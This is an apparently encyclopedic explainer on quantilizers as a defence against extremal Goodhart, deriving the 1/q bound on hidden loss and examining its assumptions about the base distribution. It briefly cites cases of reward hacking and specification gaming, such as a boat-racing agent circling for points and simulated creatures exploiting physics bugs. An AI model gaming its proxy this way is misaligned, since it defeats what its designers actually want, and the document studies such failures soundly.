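# Quantilization as protection against extremal Goodhart, and its dependence on the base distribution

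## Extremal Goodhart and the idea of a quantilizer

A quantilizer is a proposed design for an artificial agent that chooses at random among the better-scoring options in a trusted collection, whereas a conventional agent would take the single highest-scoring option. Jessica Taylor proposed it in 2015 while a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of safe AI. The design is meant to address a problem older than AI. People who want something complicated usually have to aim for something simpler that they can measure, and the measure tends to become a poor guide to what they want once they optimize it hard. The economist Charles Goodhart observed something similar in monetary policy in 1975, and the general version is called Goodhart's law.

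### Proxy, true utility and hidden loss

The proxy, written U, is the stated score by which an agent ranks its possible actions. It might be a trading profit or the points in a game. True utility, written V, is what the designers want, and they cannot fully write it down. The hidden loss of an action a is the amount by which the proxy overrates it:

c(a) = U(a) − V(a)

Suppose a trading plan scores 20 but sets off a market crash, and its designers would value the whole outcome at −80. The hidden loss is 100. (If an action can turn out in several ways, U(a) is its expected score.) Nobody can look up c for a particular action, because that requires knowing V. Any protection therefore has to work without information about which actions carry the loss.

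Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four kinds of failure, expanding a list that Garrabrant had published in December 2017. In extremal Goodhart, the kind most relevant here, the proxy and true utility agree on ordinary actions but diverge at extreme proxy scores, because the conditions that produce such scores may be very different from those in which people learned to rely on the proxy. For instance, height is a fair guide to basketball ability within the usual range of heights. But a coach who picked players by height alone would first pick Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record at 8 feet 11 inches, whose height was caused by a pituitary disorder and who needed leg braces to walk.

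Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways for this to happen. In model insufficiency, one relationship holds everywhere, but people have fitted too simple a formula to it. A low-degree polynomial can match the data well where the higher-order terms are tiny, but selecting for high scores then moves to the region where those terms dominate. In a change of regime, the relationship differs beyond some boundary. In the simplest model, the goal equals the proxy plus one constant up to a threshold score, and the proxy plus a different constant above it. Their example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design tolerance, so the highest readings go with more damage than data from ordinary weather would predict. A change of regime is worse for a designer, because even a perfect fit to the ordinary data doesn't reveal the break.

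The same thing can happen to a reward model, a machine-learning model that predicts how people would rate an answer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a hypothetical example. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model would score longer answers higher without limit, and selecting for high scores would still favour length past the point where it helps.

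Goodhart's law has three other forms. In regressional Goodhart, selecting for a high score also selects for noise that raised the score, so the chosen option is predictably worse than its score suggests, though it is still the best bet if nothing else is wrong. In causal Goodhart, someone raises the proxy in a way that does not advance the goal, like a person who carries an umbrella to make it rain. In adversarial Goodhart, another agent exploits the measure for its own aims, as in the story of people in colonial India who bred cobras to collect the bounty on dead ones.

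All of these can show up as hidden loss, and they often occur together. The extremal kind differs from the others in that choosing a less extreme action helps. With pure regressional noise, a designer who settles for the second-best score gives something up for no benefit. But if the hidden loss begins only past some extreme score, an action that scores well without being extreme may be both good and safe.

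### Why a maximiser ends up where the proxy is untested

Rearranging the definition gives U(a) = V(a) + c(a). A maximiser, meaning an agent that takes whichever action has the highest U, therefore counts a point of error as much as a point of real value. This does little harm as long as the agent compares only ordinary actions. The designers chose the proxy because it worked for those actions, so c is small and the ranking by U mostly follows V.

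Very high scores are rare among ordinary actions, however, so the designers have seen few of them. The proxy could be badly wrong about every one and still correlate well with V over everything anyone has observed. As the agent searches more widely, each new candidate is another chance to find a large error c. Real value is usually limited, as honest profit in a market is, but the error need not be. A maximiser would choose an action worth −80 that scores 20 over an action worth 9 that scores 9. The wider the search, the more likely it is that the chosen action scored highest because of error. If the proxy's errors stay small everywhere, maximising is harmless and no other method does better, but the designers would have to know that the errors stay small even for actions unlike any they have observed.

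*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) describes several examples of specification gaming by machine-learning systems. A program playing the boat-racing game CoastRunners circled one spot to collect the same boost repeatedly and never finished the race. Simulated creatures that evolved under a reward for speed grew large legs and fell over. Others gained free energy from rounding errors in the physics simulation.

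Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, stress that extremal Goodhart may come with little warning. A proxy can look sound under weak optimisation, but a stronger optimiser can cross into a different domain and behave very differently there, so tests of a weak system are poor evidence about a strong one.

An alternative is to repair the proxy by estimating its error and subtracting the estimate. In principle this works, because an agent with a good enough probability distribution over what V might be would recognize the danger in extreme actions and rate them lower. Demski and Garrabrant doubt that the distribution would be good enough. The agent would be searching for the proposals that look best according to that distribution, so the search would end up at any blind spot in it. They add that nobody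 would trust a human's judgement under such conditions, so the difficulty would remain even if a machine's judgements about value matched a person's exactly.

### How a quantilizer chooses

A quantilizer leaves the proxy unchanged and limits how hard the agent optimizes it. The limit depends on a base distribution γ, which assigns a probability to each action and which the designers trust on the whole. For example, γ might weight actions by how likely a person would be to take them. Given γ, a proxy U and a fraction q between 0 and 1, a q-quantilizer proceeds as follows.

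1. Rank the actions by proxy score, highest first.
2. Go down the ranking, adding up the probability that γ gives to each action, until the total reaches q. Everything below that point is out.
3. Draw one action at random from what remains, keeping the proportions that γ gave and scaling them up by 1/q so that they sum to one.

The fraction q measures probability under the base distribution γ, not the number of actions. Suppose an agent manages a fund, the proxy is profit, and γ describes what human traders do. The last column gives the result for q = 0.1.

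| Action | γ | U | V | c | Chance at q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break into the exchange and alter balances | 0 | 500 | −1,500 | 2,000 | 0 |
| Spread a panic and trade on the crash | 0.001 | 20 | −80 | 100 | 0.01 |
| Trade actively on the news | 0.049 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0.49 |
| Pick shares after research | 0.150 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Buy an index fund | 0.300 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Hold cash | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

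A maximiser with the same proxy would break into the exchange, but the break-in uses none of the quantilizer's allowance because no trader in the base does it. The panic and the news trading together use 0.05 of the 0.1. That leaves 0.05 for share-picking, which has probability 0.15, so the cut-off falls inside it. Dividing each amount used by 0.1 gives the last column.

In symbols, for q below 1, let M be the lowest score such that actions scoring above M have total probability at most q under γ. The chance that the quantilizer takes action a is

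- γ(a)/q if U(a) is above M,
- 0 if U(a) is below M,
- a share of whatever probability is left over if U(a) equals M.

Several actions may tie at exactly M. The closed-form definition in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) divides the leftover probability among them in proportion to their base probabilities, while Carey allows the tied actions to be ordered in any way, even if the cut-off falls between them. The choice of rule can change which action the agent takes. Under either rule, though, no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under γ. The safety argument rests on this property, which limits the expected hidden loss to 1/q times that of the base distribution. In the table, the probability of the panic rises from one in a thousand to one in a hundred, which is exactly the factor of 1/q = 10.

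At q = 1 the whole base stays eligible and the proxy plays no part, so the agent in the example imitates the traders and earns an average true utility of 2.6. As q approaches 0, the quantilizer becomes a maximiser over whatever the base can produce. Unlike an unrestricted maximiser, it can never choose the break-in, which has probability zero under γ, but it can still choose the panic, which has positive probability. Average true utility rises to 7.1 at q = 0.1, then drops to 0.1 at q = 0.01. At q = 0.001 the agent causes a crash every time, and average true utility is −80. Over the same four values of q, the average proxy score climbs from 2.7 to 8.1, 10.1 and 20, so someone who watched only the proxy would see steady improvement. Demski and Garrabrant call quantilization risky because lowering q seems to improve performance until a failure that may come suddenly.

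They also illustrate why the method works with a heap of apples, one of which is rotten. Someone who picks at random can rely on the heap being mostly good, and will very probably get a good apple without inspecting any. Someone who searches for the apple that is most extreme in some respect has no such assurance, because that apple may be the rotten one.

### Satisficing made precise

The idea grew out of work on systems that avoid edge cases. An earlier forum post, *Learning a concept using only positive examples*, suggested comparing a system's behaviour with a "natural" distribution. The post index in LessWrong's *Quantilization* dates Taylor's post on quantilizers and their cost constraint to 28 September 2015. It dates a second post, which presents quantilizers as a way around Goodhart's law, to 9 January 2016. The formal paper, *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited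 Optimization*, appeared at a workshop on AI, ethics and society in 2016.

According to MIRI's announcement, *New paper*, its aim was to formalise "satisficing", which means taking an action that reaches some minimum level of expected utility instead of the best one available. This definition leaves open which of the sufficient actions the agent will take. A satisficer that wants a profit of at least 7 may choose any of the top four rows of the table, including the break-in. It may also build a maximiser and hand over the job, since a maximiser would be very good at reaching the threshold. A quantilizer specifies how likely each sufficient action is, based on its probability under the base distribution γ. If delegating to a maximiser is very unlikely under γ, the quantilizer will seldom or never do it, however well it scores. This restraint comes entirely from γ, so if people in the base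 distribution routinely handed their decisions to maximisers, the same objection would apply to the quantilizer.

LessWrong describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a design that could be built in practice. Anyone deciding whether to rely on one, or on an approximation, needs to know exactly what the 1/q limit guarantees and what it assumes about hidden loss. The table lists c for every action, but real designers don't know these values. At best, they have grounds for believing that the average of c under the base distribution is small.

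Demski and Garrabrant ask where trusted base distributions are supposed to come from and how anyone would estimate their average error, and they leave both questions open. In a toy model in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), the results depended heavily on where the proxy's errors lay. When the proxy overrated rare, poor outputs, gradually shifting probability from the base towards higher-scoring outputs first raised true reward from 0.31 to about 0.67, and shifting it further lowered true reward to 0.40. When the proxy's largest error was on an output that was already common, true reward fell from the start. It also fell under best-of-n, which draws n samples from the base and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. This second failure is not extremal Goodhart, because the proxy's error concerns an ordinary output, so a rule that keeps the agent close to ordinary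 behaviour offers little protection.

Lastly, quantilization can reduce capability. Suppose the table had one more row, for a brilliant and harmless strategy that no trader has ever thought of. Its base probability would be zero, so the quantilizer would pass over it just as it passes over the break-in. The loss in capability depends on the base's coverage, which is how much probability it gives to actions that succeed at the task.

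## Deriving the limit on expected hidden loss

A quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as γ does, and the limit on expected hidden loss follows from this in a few lines of algebra.

Let Q(a) be the probability that a q-quantilizer takes action a. Suppose c(a) is never negative, so the proxy may overrate an action but never underrates one. Let k be the expected hidden loss of the base distribution, the sum of γ(a)c(a) over all actions. In practice, k is an upper limit on this loss that the designers have some reason to believe. Carey calls human demonstrations "k-adequate" when they meet such a limit. The idea is that a good teacher may leave something out of the instructions, as long as the teacher's own behaviour shows it.

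### From a limited ratio to a limited loss

The density ratio Q(a)/γ(a) is exactly 1/q for an action that scores above the cut-off M, and zero for an action below it. Only the actions that tie at M need checking. The quantilizer has to collect a total base probability of q. It takes everything above M and then draws on the tied actions for the rest. They always hold enough, because otherwise the cut-off would lie lower. No tied action can contribute more than its whole base probability, so after scaling up by 1/q none ends with more than γ(a)/q. In the fund example, share-picking lay across the cut-off at q = 0.1, so it became about 3.3 times likelier, not 10 times. For every action, then,

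Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q

Multiplying both sides by c(a) preserves the inequality because c(a) is not negative. (For an action with a negative hidden loss the inequality would flip, and the proof would fail here.) Adding up over all actions gives

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ γ(a)c(a) ≤ k/q

The left-hand side is the quantilizer's expected hidden loss, so this is the cap. Since V(a) = U(a) − c(a), it also puts a floor under the expected true utility:

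expected V ≥ expected U − k/q

Designers can estimate the expected proxy score by running the quantilizer in simulation, but the last term depends on k, which they cannot learn from proxy scores. In the fund example, k is 0.1, because the panic has probability 0.001 and a hidden loss of 100. The floor is 8.1 − 1 = 7.1 at q = 0.1, 10.1 − 10 = 0.1 at q = 0.01, and 20 − 100 = −80 at q = 0.001. These values equal the quantilizer's average true utilities, so the guarantee is tight in this example.

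A similar argument limits the chance of a disaster without requiring an estimate of how bad it would be. Let p be the total probability of dangerous actions under γ, and let the loss be 1 for each dangerous action and 0 for every other action. The expected loss is then the probability of taking a dangerous action, so the quantilizer takes one with probability at most p/q. MIRI gives the example of a system that is supposed to cure cancer and could lower cancer rates by making some other fatal illness more common. If that plan had a probability of one in a million under γ, a 0.01-quantilizer would adopt it with probability at most one in 10,000, however well it scored. The limit is uninformative when q is less than or equal to p, because p/q is then at least 1.

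Designers who know only k can still limit the chance of a large loss. Under γ, actions with a hidden loss of t or more have a total probability of at most k/t, because otherwise they alone would push the average hidden loss above k. Under the quantilizer, their total probability is at most k/(qt). With k = 1 and q = 0.1, for example, the chance of a hidden loss of 1,000 or more is at most 1 in 100.

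These limits on averages and probabilities apply to a single decision, and repeated decisions need a separate calculation. An expected loss of 10 may mean a loss of 10 every time, or a loss of 1,000 once in a hundred draws and none otherwise. Designers who could survive the first but not the second should check the limit on probability, p/q, before the limit on expected loss, k/q.

### An example with 10,000 plans

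Suppose γ makes 10,000 plans equally likely. Ten of them are exploits, which score higher on the proxy than all the others and carry a hidden loss of 1,000 each. The other plans carry none. An agent that imitates the base distribution picks an exploit in one of every thousand decisions on average, so its expected hidden loss is 1 per decision.

At q = 0.1, the top 1,000 plans are eligible. All ten exploits are among them, so the chance of drawing one is 1 in 100 and the expected hidden loss is 10. At q = 0.01, ten of the 100 eligible plans are exploits, and the expected loss is 100. At q = 0.001, only the ten exploits are eligible, so the loss is always 1,000.

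The next table compares these figures with those for the same ten exploits at other ranks. The random-ranks column averages over all possible orders.

| q | Eligible plans | Cap on expected loss | Exploits at ranks 1–10 | Exploits at ranks 501–510 | Exploits at random ranks | Exploits in the bottom half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
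| 0.01 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

When the exploits occupy the top ten ranks, which is the purest form of extremal Goodhart, the loss equals the cap in every row. Quantilization makes each action above the cut-off exactly 1/q times as likely, so if all the hidden loss lies above the cut-off, the expected loss grows by a factor of 1/q. Exploits at ranks 501 to 510 also reach the cap at q = 0.1, but a strict enough quantilizer excludes them. Selecting by proxy score adds no hidden loss on average if the proxy's errors are unrelated to rank, and it removes the errors if they are confined to low-scoring plans.

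Even with the exploits at the top, the loss stops rising with the cap once q is small enough. At q = 0.0001, only one plan is eligible and the cap is 10,000, but the agent still loses 1,000, because no plan in the example loses more than that.

The top row is the same in all four cases, so designers who watched people draw plans from the base and recorded only the average hidden loss could not tell which case they were in. The cap is the only figure they could rely on.

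### Why no other rule guarantees more

Taylor proved that no rule guarantees more than quantilization does from the same information, and Carey restates the result with a proof.

Suppose an agent S takes some action a* with probability greater than γ(a*)/q, and all the hidden loss comes from that action, with c(a*) = k/γ(a*) and c = 0 everywhere else. The expected loss under the base distribution is γ(a*) × k/γ(a*) = k, as the designers believed. The agent's expected loss is k × S(a*)/γ(a*), which is more than k/q. An agent that exceeds the ratio on even one action therefore has a higher worst-case expected loss than the quantilizer. If γ(a*) is zero, the worst case has no limit, because a* never occurs under the base distribution and its hidden loss can be arbitrarily large without affecting k.

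The same construction shows that any agent's worst-case expected loss is k times its highest density ratio. (The logarithm of that ratio is called the Rényi divergence of infinite order.) An agent can behave like the base on nearly every action and still have a very weak guarantee if it takes a single action far more often than the base does.

This is why a quantilizer draws at random. Always taking the plan at the 99th percentile would be simpler, and that plan scores well without being extreme, but the possible loss would be much larger. Each of the 10,000 plans has probability 0.0001 under γ, so a plan the agent always takes has a density ratio of 10,000. If that plan carried all of the base's hidden loss, the agent would lose 10,000 at every decision, whereas a 0.01-quantilizer would lose at most 100 on average. The problem is worse when actions vary continuously, as the angle of a steering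 wheel does. Carey points out that each exact action then has probability zero, so a rule that settles on one action has no limit on its loss. This applies even to methods that choose the single action with the best weighted sum of proxy score and resemblance to human demonstrations.

Designers could also trim the top of the ranking, where exploits seem most likely, and sample between the 90th and 99th percentiles. In the example, this would remove all ten exploits, but it would also shrink the eligible set from 1,000 plans to 900 and so raise the highest density ratio from 10 to about 11.1. If the exploits were inside the band instead, the agent would lose about 11.1 on average instead of 10, and it would also have given up the best-scoring honest plans. Trimming is an improvement only if designers know roughly where the errors begin. If they knew the full probability distribution of the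 proxy's error, they could do better still by calculating the best percentile and taking the action there every time. However, that calculation can be sensitive to small mistakes about how often very large errors occur, and the quantilizer is meant for people who have no such knowledge.

It remains to show that the quantilizer scores best among the agents that respect the ratio. The idea is that each action can hold at most γ(a)/q of probability, an agent has a total of 1 to hand out, and the way to get the highest average score is to fill the top-ranked action to its limit, then the next, and so on until nothing is left. A quantilizer does exactly this. For a proof, let S be any other agent with S(a) ≤ γ(a)/q for every action, and consider the sum

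Σ (Q(a) − S(a)) × (U(a) − M)

Above the cut-off, Q(a) is at its limit, so neither factor is negative. Below the cut-off, Q(a) is zero, so neither factor is positive. The product is at least zero in both cases, and actions that score exactly M contribute nothing, so the whole sum is at least zero. Since Q and S each add up to 1, the terms in M cancel, and the quantilizer's expected proxy score is at least as high as that of S.

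For any agent whose highest density ratio is r, a quantilizer with q = 1/r has an expected proxy score at least as high and a worst-case loss no greater. That quantilizer therefore guarantees at least as much true utility as the agent does. The value of q that gives the best guarantee depends on k and on how steeply proxy scores rise towards the top of the ranking.

The theorem only compares guarantees. If the proxy is correct everywhere, a maximiser will achieve more true utility than any quantilizer, but knowing k alone isn't enough to guarantee this in advance.

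### Planning for the worst true utility

Taylor also gave a second account of the quantilizer, which begins with the accuracy of the proxy. Here U is an estimate of V. The designers know only that its average error under γ, meaning the average of |U(a) − V(a)|, is at most k. Many different true utilities are consistent with that, and the agent plans for the worst of them. It chooses its probabilities S to make the following quantity as large as possible:

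the minimum of expected V under S, over every V whose average distance from U under γ is at most k

The problem can be treated as a game in which an opponent sees S and then chooses V, with an average error under γ of at most k. Setting V above U anywhere would use up some of the allowed error and help the agent, so the opponent never does it. c = U − V is therefore never negative, and the problem is the same as before. Each unit of average error under γ that the opponent places on action a adds S(a)/γ(a) units of expected loss, so the opponent places all of it on the action with the highest density ratio. The agent's best defence is to keep every ratio within a common limit and, starting from the top of the ranking, give each action as much probability as the limit allows, which makes the agent a quantilizer.

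In the fund example, the two sides match at 7.22. With k = 0.1, a 0.05-quantilizer chooses the panic with probability 0.02 and news trading with probability 0.98. Its expected proxy score is 9.22, so its floor is 9.22 − 0.1/0.05 = 7.22. No agent can guarantee more. If the opponent moves first, it can make every action that scores above 7.22 worth exactly 7.22. The hidden loss is then 12.78 for the panic and 1.78 for news trading, and the average loss under γ is 0.1, the whole budget. Devaluing the break-in uses none of the budget, because its base probability is zero. Since no action is now worth more than 7.22, no agent can earn more than that. The opponent's best opening move is a true utility that agrees with the proxy up to a certain score and stays flat beyond it, which is a mild case of extremal Goodhart.

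In Taylor's version the agent may also decline to act, which counts as a true utility of zero, so it should act only if its floor is above zero. A 0.1-quantilizer, whose floor is 7.1, should therefore run the fund, but a 0.001-quantilizer, whose floor is −80, should not.

Real proxies don't have an adversary choosing their errors. The best reason to plan for the worst case anyway is that a strong search has a similar effect, since it tends to end up at the proxy's largest errors. But when errors are unrelated to rank, as in the random column of the table, designers who planned for the worst case gave up a higher proxy score for protection they didn't need, because a smaller q would have raised the score without increasing hidden loss.

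### A limit relative to the base

The proof of the cap does not use the proxy. An agent that sampled from the lowest-scoring tenth of the base distribution, or from a tenth chosen at random, would also have density ratios of at most 10 and therefore the same cap as a 0.1-quantilizer. The proxy affects how much the agent achieves within the cap, but the protection comes only from limiting how far the agent departs from γ. The protection therefore requires no knowledge of where the proxy fails, and it covers errors that nobody has thought of.

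For the same reason, the limit is always a multiple of the base distribution's expected loss. MIRI states that the expected loss from relying on a 0.1-quantilizer is at most 10 times that from relying on γ. Whether that is tolerable depends on how much the base loses. Suppose that the 10,000 plans came from more reckless people and included 500 exploits at the top of the ranking instead of ten. The base would lose 50 on average. A 0.1-quantilizer would draw an exploit half the time and lose 500 on average, which is still within the guarantee. At q = 0.01, every eligible plan would be an exploit.

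Raising q lowers the multiple 1/q, but only down to 1. At q = 1 the agent imitates the base distribution and has the same expected hidden loss, so no setting of q can guarantee an expected hidden loss below that of the base.

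## Checking what the guarantee assumes about hidden loss

Before relying on the 1/q cap, designers have to check that the base distribution's expected hidden loss, k, is finite and small enough that they could tolerate 1/q times as much. They also have to check that the distribution's actions are not much better than their proxy scores suggest. The proof of the cap rules out such actions by assuming that c(a) is never negative. This second check is easy to overlook because an action that turns out better than its score sounds harmless.

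### Whether the average is finite

The average hidden loss can be infinite even if every individual loss is finite. Suppose that under γ a loss of 10 has probability 1 in 100, a loss of 100 has probability 1 in 1,000, a loss of 1,000 has probability 1 in 10,000, and so on without end. Each size of loss adds 0.1 to the average, so the total has no limit. A record of 1,000 past decisions would probably contain nothing worse than a loss of 100, and would show an average of about 0.2. Designers therefore need some reason beyond past results to think that very large losses are rare enough.

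The proof of the guarantee doesn't require an upper limit on the hidden loss of each action. An action can carry a loss of any size if its base probability is small enough to keep the average at k. A commenter on *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Jermyn's forum post about building quantilizers from models that imitate human text, says that the guarantee does require such a limit, and Jermyn agrees, adding that useful limits may not exist. A limit does make k easier to estimate. For example, if losses occur with probability at most 1 in 1,000 and none exceeds 500, k is at most 0.5.

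### When losses and benefits cancel

An action has a hidden benefit when it is worth more than its proxy score, which makes c negative. Suppose 1% of base actions have a hidden loss of 1,000 each, another 1% have a hidden benefit of 1,000 each, and the proxy is right about the rest. The base's expected hidden loss is then zero. Multiplying by 1/q still gives zero, so designers who ignored the sign of c would conclude that quantilization adds no hidden loss.

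But the harmful actions might all rank in the top tenth by proxy score and the beneficial ones below it. A 0.1-quantilizer would then never take a beneficial action, and would take a harmful one with probability 0.1, ten times the base probability, for an expected hidden loss of 100. If proxy scores are spread evenly between 0 and 10, imitating the base distribution gives an average true utility of 5, while the quantilizer averages 9.5 − 100 = −90.5.

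This can happen because a quantilizer limits how much more likely an action becomes, but not how much less likely. It excludes 1 − q of the base's probability, which may include every action that offset the losses. Selection by proxy score tends to exclude those actions because, of two actions with the same true utility, the one with the larger hidden loss has the higher score. For instance, a laboratory that ranked its projects by the number of papers they produced would tend to drop slow projects that might open up a new field.

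Designers can avoid the problem by leaving benefits out of the estimate, counting each negative c as zero before averaging under γ. In the example, this gross loss is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, and dividing by q = 0.1 gives 100, which is exactly what the quantilizer loses. This version of the cap holds however large the hidden benefits are. But gross loss is harder to estimate, because a record of overall results shows only losses net of benefits.

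The limit on the probability of a dangerous action, p/q, also survives, because benefits elsewhere can't change how often the base takes such actions.

### What different assumptions allow

Carey works out which agents have the best guarantee when k is a net figure, with benefits offsetting losses. The setting, which Carey calls a robust reward problem, consists of a set of actions, a proxy, a distribution of human demonstrations that serves as γ, and a set of possible hidden-loss functions. The agent chooses a probability for each action. Its guarantee is its expected true utility under the worst of those functions whose average under γ is at most k.

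The answer depends on what else the designers know about c. In the table below, b is the largest possible hidden benefit and L is the largest possible hidden loss.

| What designers know besides k | Imitation | q-quantilizer, q below 1 | Maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits at most b, losses of any size | base's average U − k | quantilizer's average U − k/q − (1 − q)b/q | none if γ never takes its action |
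| Losses at most L, benefits of any size | base's average U − k | quantilizer's average U − L | highest U − L |
| No limit on either | base's average U − k | none | none |

If hidden benefits are limited, so that no action's hidden loss is below −b, then adding b to every action's hidden loss makes all the losses zero or more, and the ordinary proof applies. The base distribution's average shifted loss is at most k + b, so the quantilizer's is at most (k + b)/q. Subtracting b gives a bound of k/q + (1 − q)b/q on the quantilizer's average hidden loss, which reduces to the usual k/q when b is zero.

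The extra term grows quickly as q falls. In the fund example, k is 0.1 and a 0.1-quantilizer has a floor of 7.1 when b is zero. If actions might be worth up to 1 point more than their scores, the cap on hidden loss rises from 1 to 10 and the floor drops to −1.9, below the 2.6 that imitation guarantees. A milder quantilizer with q = 0.5 has an average proxy score of 5.4 and a cap of 1.2, so its floor is 4.2, higher than both.

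Carey proves that in this case, for any agent, some quantilizer has at least as good a guarantee, counting imitation as the quantilizer with q = 1. The argument resembles the one for non-negative losses. An opponent assigns a large loss to the action with the highest density ratio and a benefit of b to all the others, which keeps the base distribution's average loss at k.

For the cancelling example, with k = 0, b = 1,000 and q = 0.1, the formula gives a cap of 9,000, although the quantilizer lost only 100. The cap is so high because k and b alone don't rule out a much worse case, in which each action in the top tenth of the base has a hidden loss of 9,000 and each of the others has a hidden benefit of 1,000. The average hidden loss over the base would still be zero, but the quantilizer would lose 9,000 every time.

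The limit on benefits is easiest to defend when anything the proxy omits can only make an outcome worse. In one of Carey's test tasks, a pinball game, the proxy is the score, and true utility is the score minus a penalty for keeping the ball trapped between two bumpers. True utility can never exceed the score, so b is zero. In another task, the proxy is how far a simulated hopping robot leans forward, while true utility depends on how far it travels and how long it keeps going. A gait can be far better than its lean suggests, so the limit on benefits fails.

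If losses are capped but benefits are not, a quantilizer with q below 1 never has the best guarantee. An opponent can give every eligible action the maximum loss L and hide an enormous benefit in an action below the cut-off, which brings the base distribution's average loss back down to k. The quantilizer then loses L every time. A maximiser can't lose more than L either, and it has a higher proxy score, so its guarantee is better. Imitation may be better still, because it takes the action with the enormous benefit as often as the base distribution does.

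The choice between maximising and imitating the traders depends on L, the largest loss an action could hide. If the fund's designers knew only that L was at most 2,000, maximising would guarantee 500 − 2,000 = −1,500, so they should imitate the traders, which guarantees 2.6. If the limit were 400, maximising would guarantee 100 and be the better choice. This reasoning suits an agent with a small budget, which can waste the money but do nothing worse. It helps little with an agent that could cause a disaster, because L would be very large.

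As worded, Carey's theorem for this case rules out any strategy that guarantees more than imitation or more than maximising. That can't be right when the two guarantees differ, because the better strategy then guarantees more than the other. The proof supports a weaker claim, that no strategy beats the better of the two. It splits any agent's behaviour into a share that copies the base and a remainder that never takes at least one of the base's actions. The opponent assigns the maximum loss to every action in the remainder and a large benefit to the action the remainder avoids. The agent's guarantee is then at most a weighted average of the guarantees from imitation and maximising, so it can't exceed the higher of the two.

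**If neither hidden losses nor hidden benefits have a limit,** an opponent can make the expected loss of any agent that differs from the base as large as they like. Such an agent takes at least one action more often than the base does and another less often. The opponent can put a loss on the first and a benefit on the second, sized to cancel under γ. They don't cancel under the agent's probabilities, so the agent has an expected loss that grows in proportion as both are scaled up. For example, suppose the base chooses between two actions with equal probability and the agent takes one of them 51% of the time. If that action hides a loss of a million and the other hides a benefit of a million, the base's expected loss is zero and the agent's is 20,000.

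Carey's result allows losses to grow without limit as long as benefits offset them. Only imitation keeps a guarantee in that case, because it preserves the exact proportions in which losses and benefits cancel. This restriction does not apply to designers who can limit the gross loss.

### Butterfly effects

Taylor worried that ordinary human behaviour might have large consequences that cancel out. Small actions can have big effects in the distant future, often called butterfly effects. A driver who leaves home a minute late changes which cars meet at a junction, and perhaps who has an accident or meets a future spouse. Many ordinary actions could therefore turn out very good or very bad in the long run, and their average effect may be close to zero even though the gross loss is enormous. MIRI accordingly notes that quantilizers behave poorly in settings where "ordinary" actions tend to have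 very high or very low expected utility.

An action's expected utility depends on what the agent can predict. As long as nobody can predict which late departure leads to an accident, every departure time has much the same expected utility, and an agent that ranks them cannot favour the harmful ones. A sufficiently capable agent might be able to predict the difference. Actions that looked interchangeable to the people in the base would then have very different expected utilities, and ranking them by proxy score could separate the losses from the benefits. So a base with the same people behaving the same way can satisfy Taylor's assumptions when a weak predictor ranks its actions and violate them when a strong one does.

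Prediction causes harm only if the proxy also favours actions with bad remote effects. If the proxy's ranking is unrelated to those effects, losses and benefits stay in proportion on average and continue to cancel. Ranking trades by their profit over the next hour probably does little to sort them by their effects a century later. Ranking plans by their results over several decades is more worrying, because the same chains of events may determine both the score and the damage. Taylor left open how serious the problem would be in practice and how designers might reduce it.

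### Targeted impact

Taylor's paper also proposes "targeted impact", which demands less of the agent. As MIRI describes it, a quantilizer needs to have a low impact only in some restricted domain. The designers of a trading agent might, for example, care about the stability of the exchange but accept whatever its trades do to the price of one company's shares. They would then need to limit the base's expected loss only with respect to stability. Remote effects elsewhere would still happen, but the calculation would leave them out, however large they were.

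Jermyn could not see how targeted impact improves on ordinary quantilization. The condition at the end of Taylor's section on targeted impact is the same as the one in the section before it, so the two seem to produce the same algorithm. If they do, an agent built for targeted impact samples from the same base with the same cut-off and is as dangerous as an ordinary quantilizer. Jermyn asked readers to clarify, but no one who replied to the post did.

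One way to reconcile the two is to read targeted impact as a weaker claim about the same agent. The limit on density ratios applies to any non-negative loss, including one that counts only damage in a chosen domain. Designers who can estimate the base's average damage in that domain can therefore bound the quantilizer's average damage there, even if they know nothing about its effects elsewhere. This reading gives them less to check, but it doesn't make the agent safer or resolve Jermyn's doubt about the algorithm.

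### A proxy that is bad throughout its upper range

Sometimes the only way to get a high proxy score is to incur a high hidden loss, and then every agent that prefers high scores does badly.

Suppose γ makes 10,000 plans equally likely. The top 1,000 each score 10 on the proxy and have a hidden loss of 50, while the other 9,000 score 5 and have no hidden loss. Imitating the base distribution gives an average hidden loss of 5 and an average true utility of 0.5. At q = 0.5, the average hidden loss rises to 10 and average true utility falls to −4. At q = 0.1, every eligible plan has the hidden loss of 50, so true utility is always −40. Lowering q further changes nothing, because the remaining plans are just as bad. In this example, any q below 1 gives a lower average true utility than imitating the base distribution.

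Both conditions hold in this example. The base's expected hidden loss is 5, there are no hidden benefits, and the quantilizer at q = 0.1 stays within its cap of 5/0.1 = 50. Designers who knew k could have calculated the floor of 10 − 50 = −40 in advance, and would have imitated the base or looked for a better proxy. They would also probably notice the problem by inspecting plans, because the base produces a harmful one one time in ten. If reviewers can recognize the loss, a few plans from the top tenth would reveal it.

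The cap still limits how often the agent chooses any particular plan. If one of the 1,000 harmful plans were catastrophic and scored slightly higher than the rest, a maximiser would choose it every time, while the 0.1-quantilizer would choose it once in 1,000 decisions on average.

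## Choosing a base distribution

Since the cap is a multiple of the base's expected hidden loss, designers can trust γ only if sampling from it without selection has a very low expected hidden loss. Familiar human behaviour doesn't always meet this condition. If the proxy were arrival time, an agent that sampled from drivers' habits would start with a high hidden loss, because many drivers read messages at the wheel. Random behaviour can meet the condition in some settings. For example, a coffee-making robot that sends random signals to its motors mostly twitches on the floor, which is useless but does little damage.

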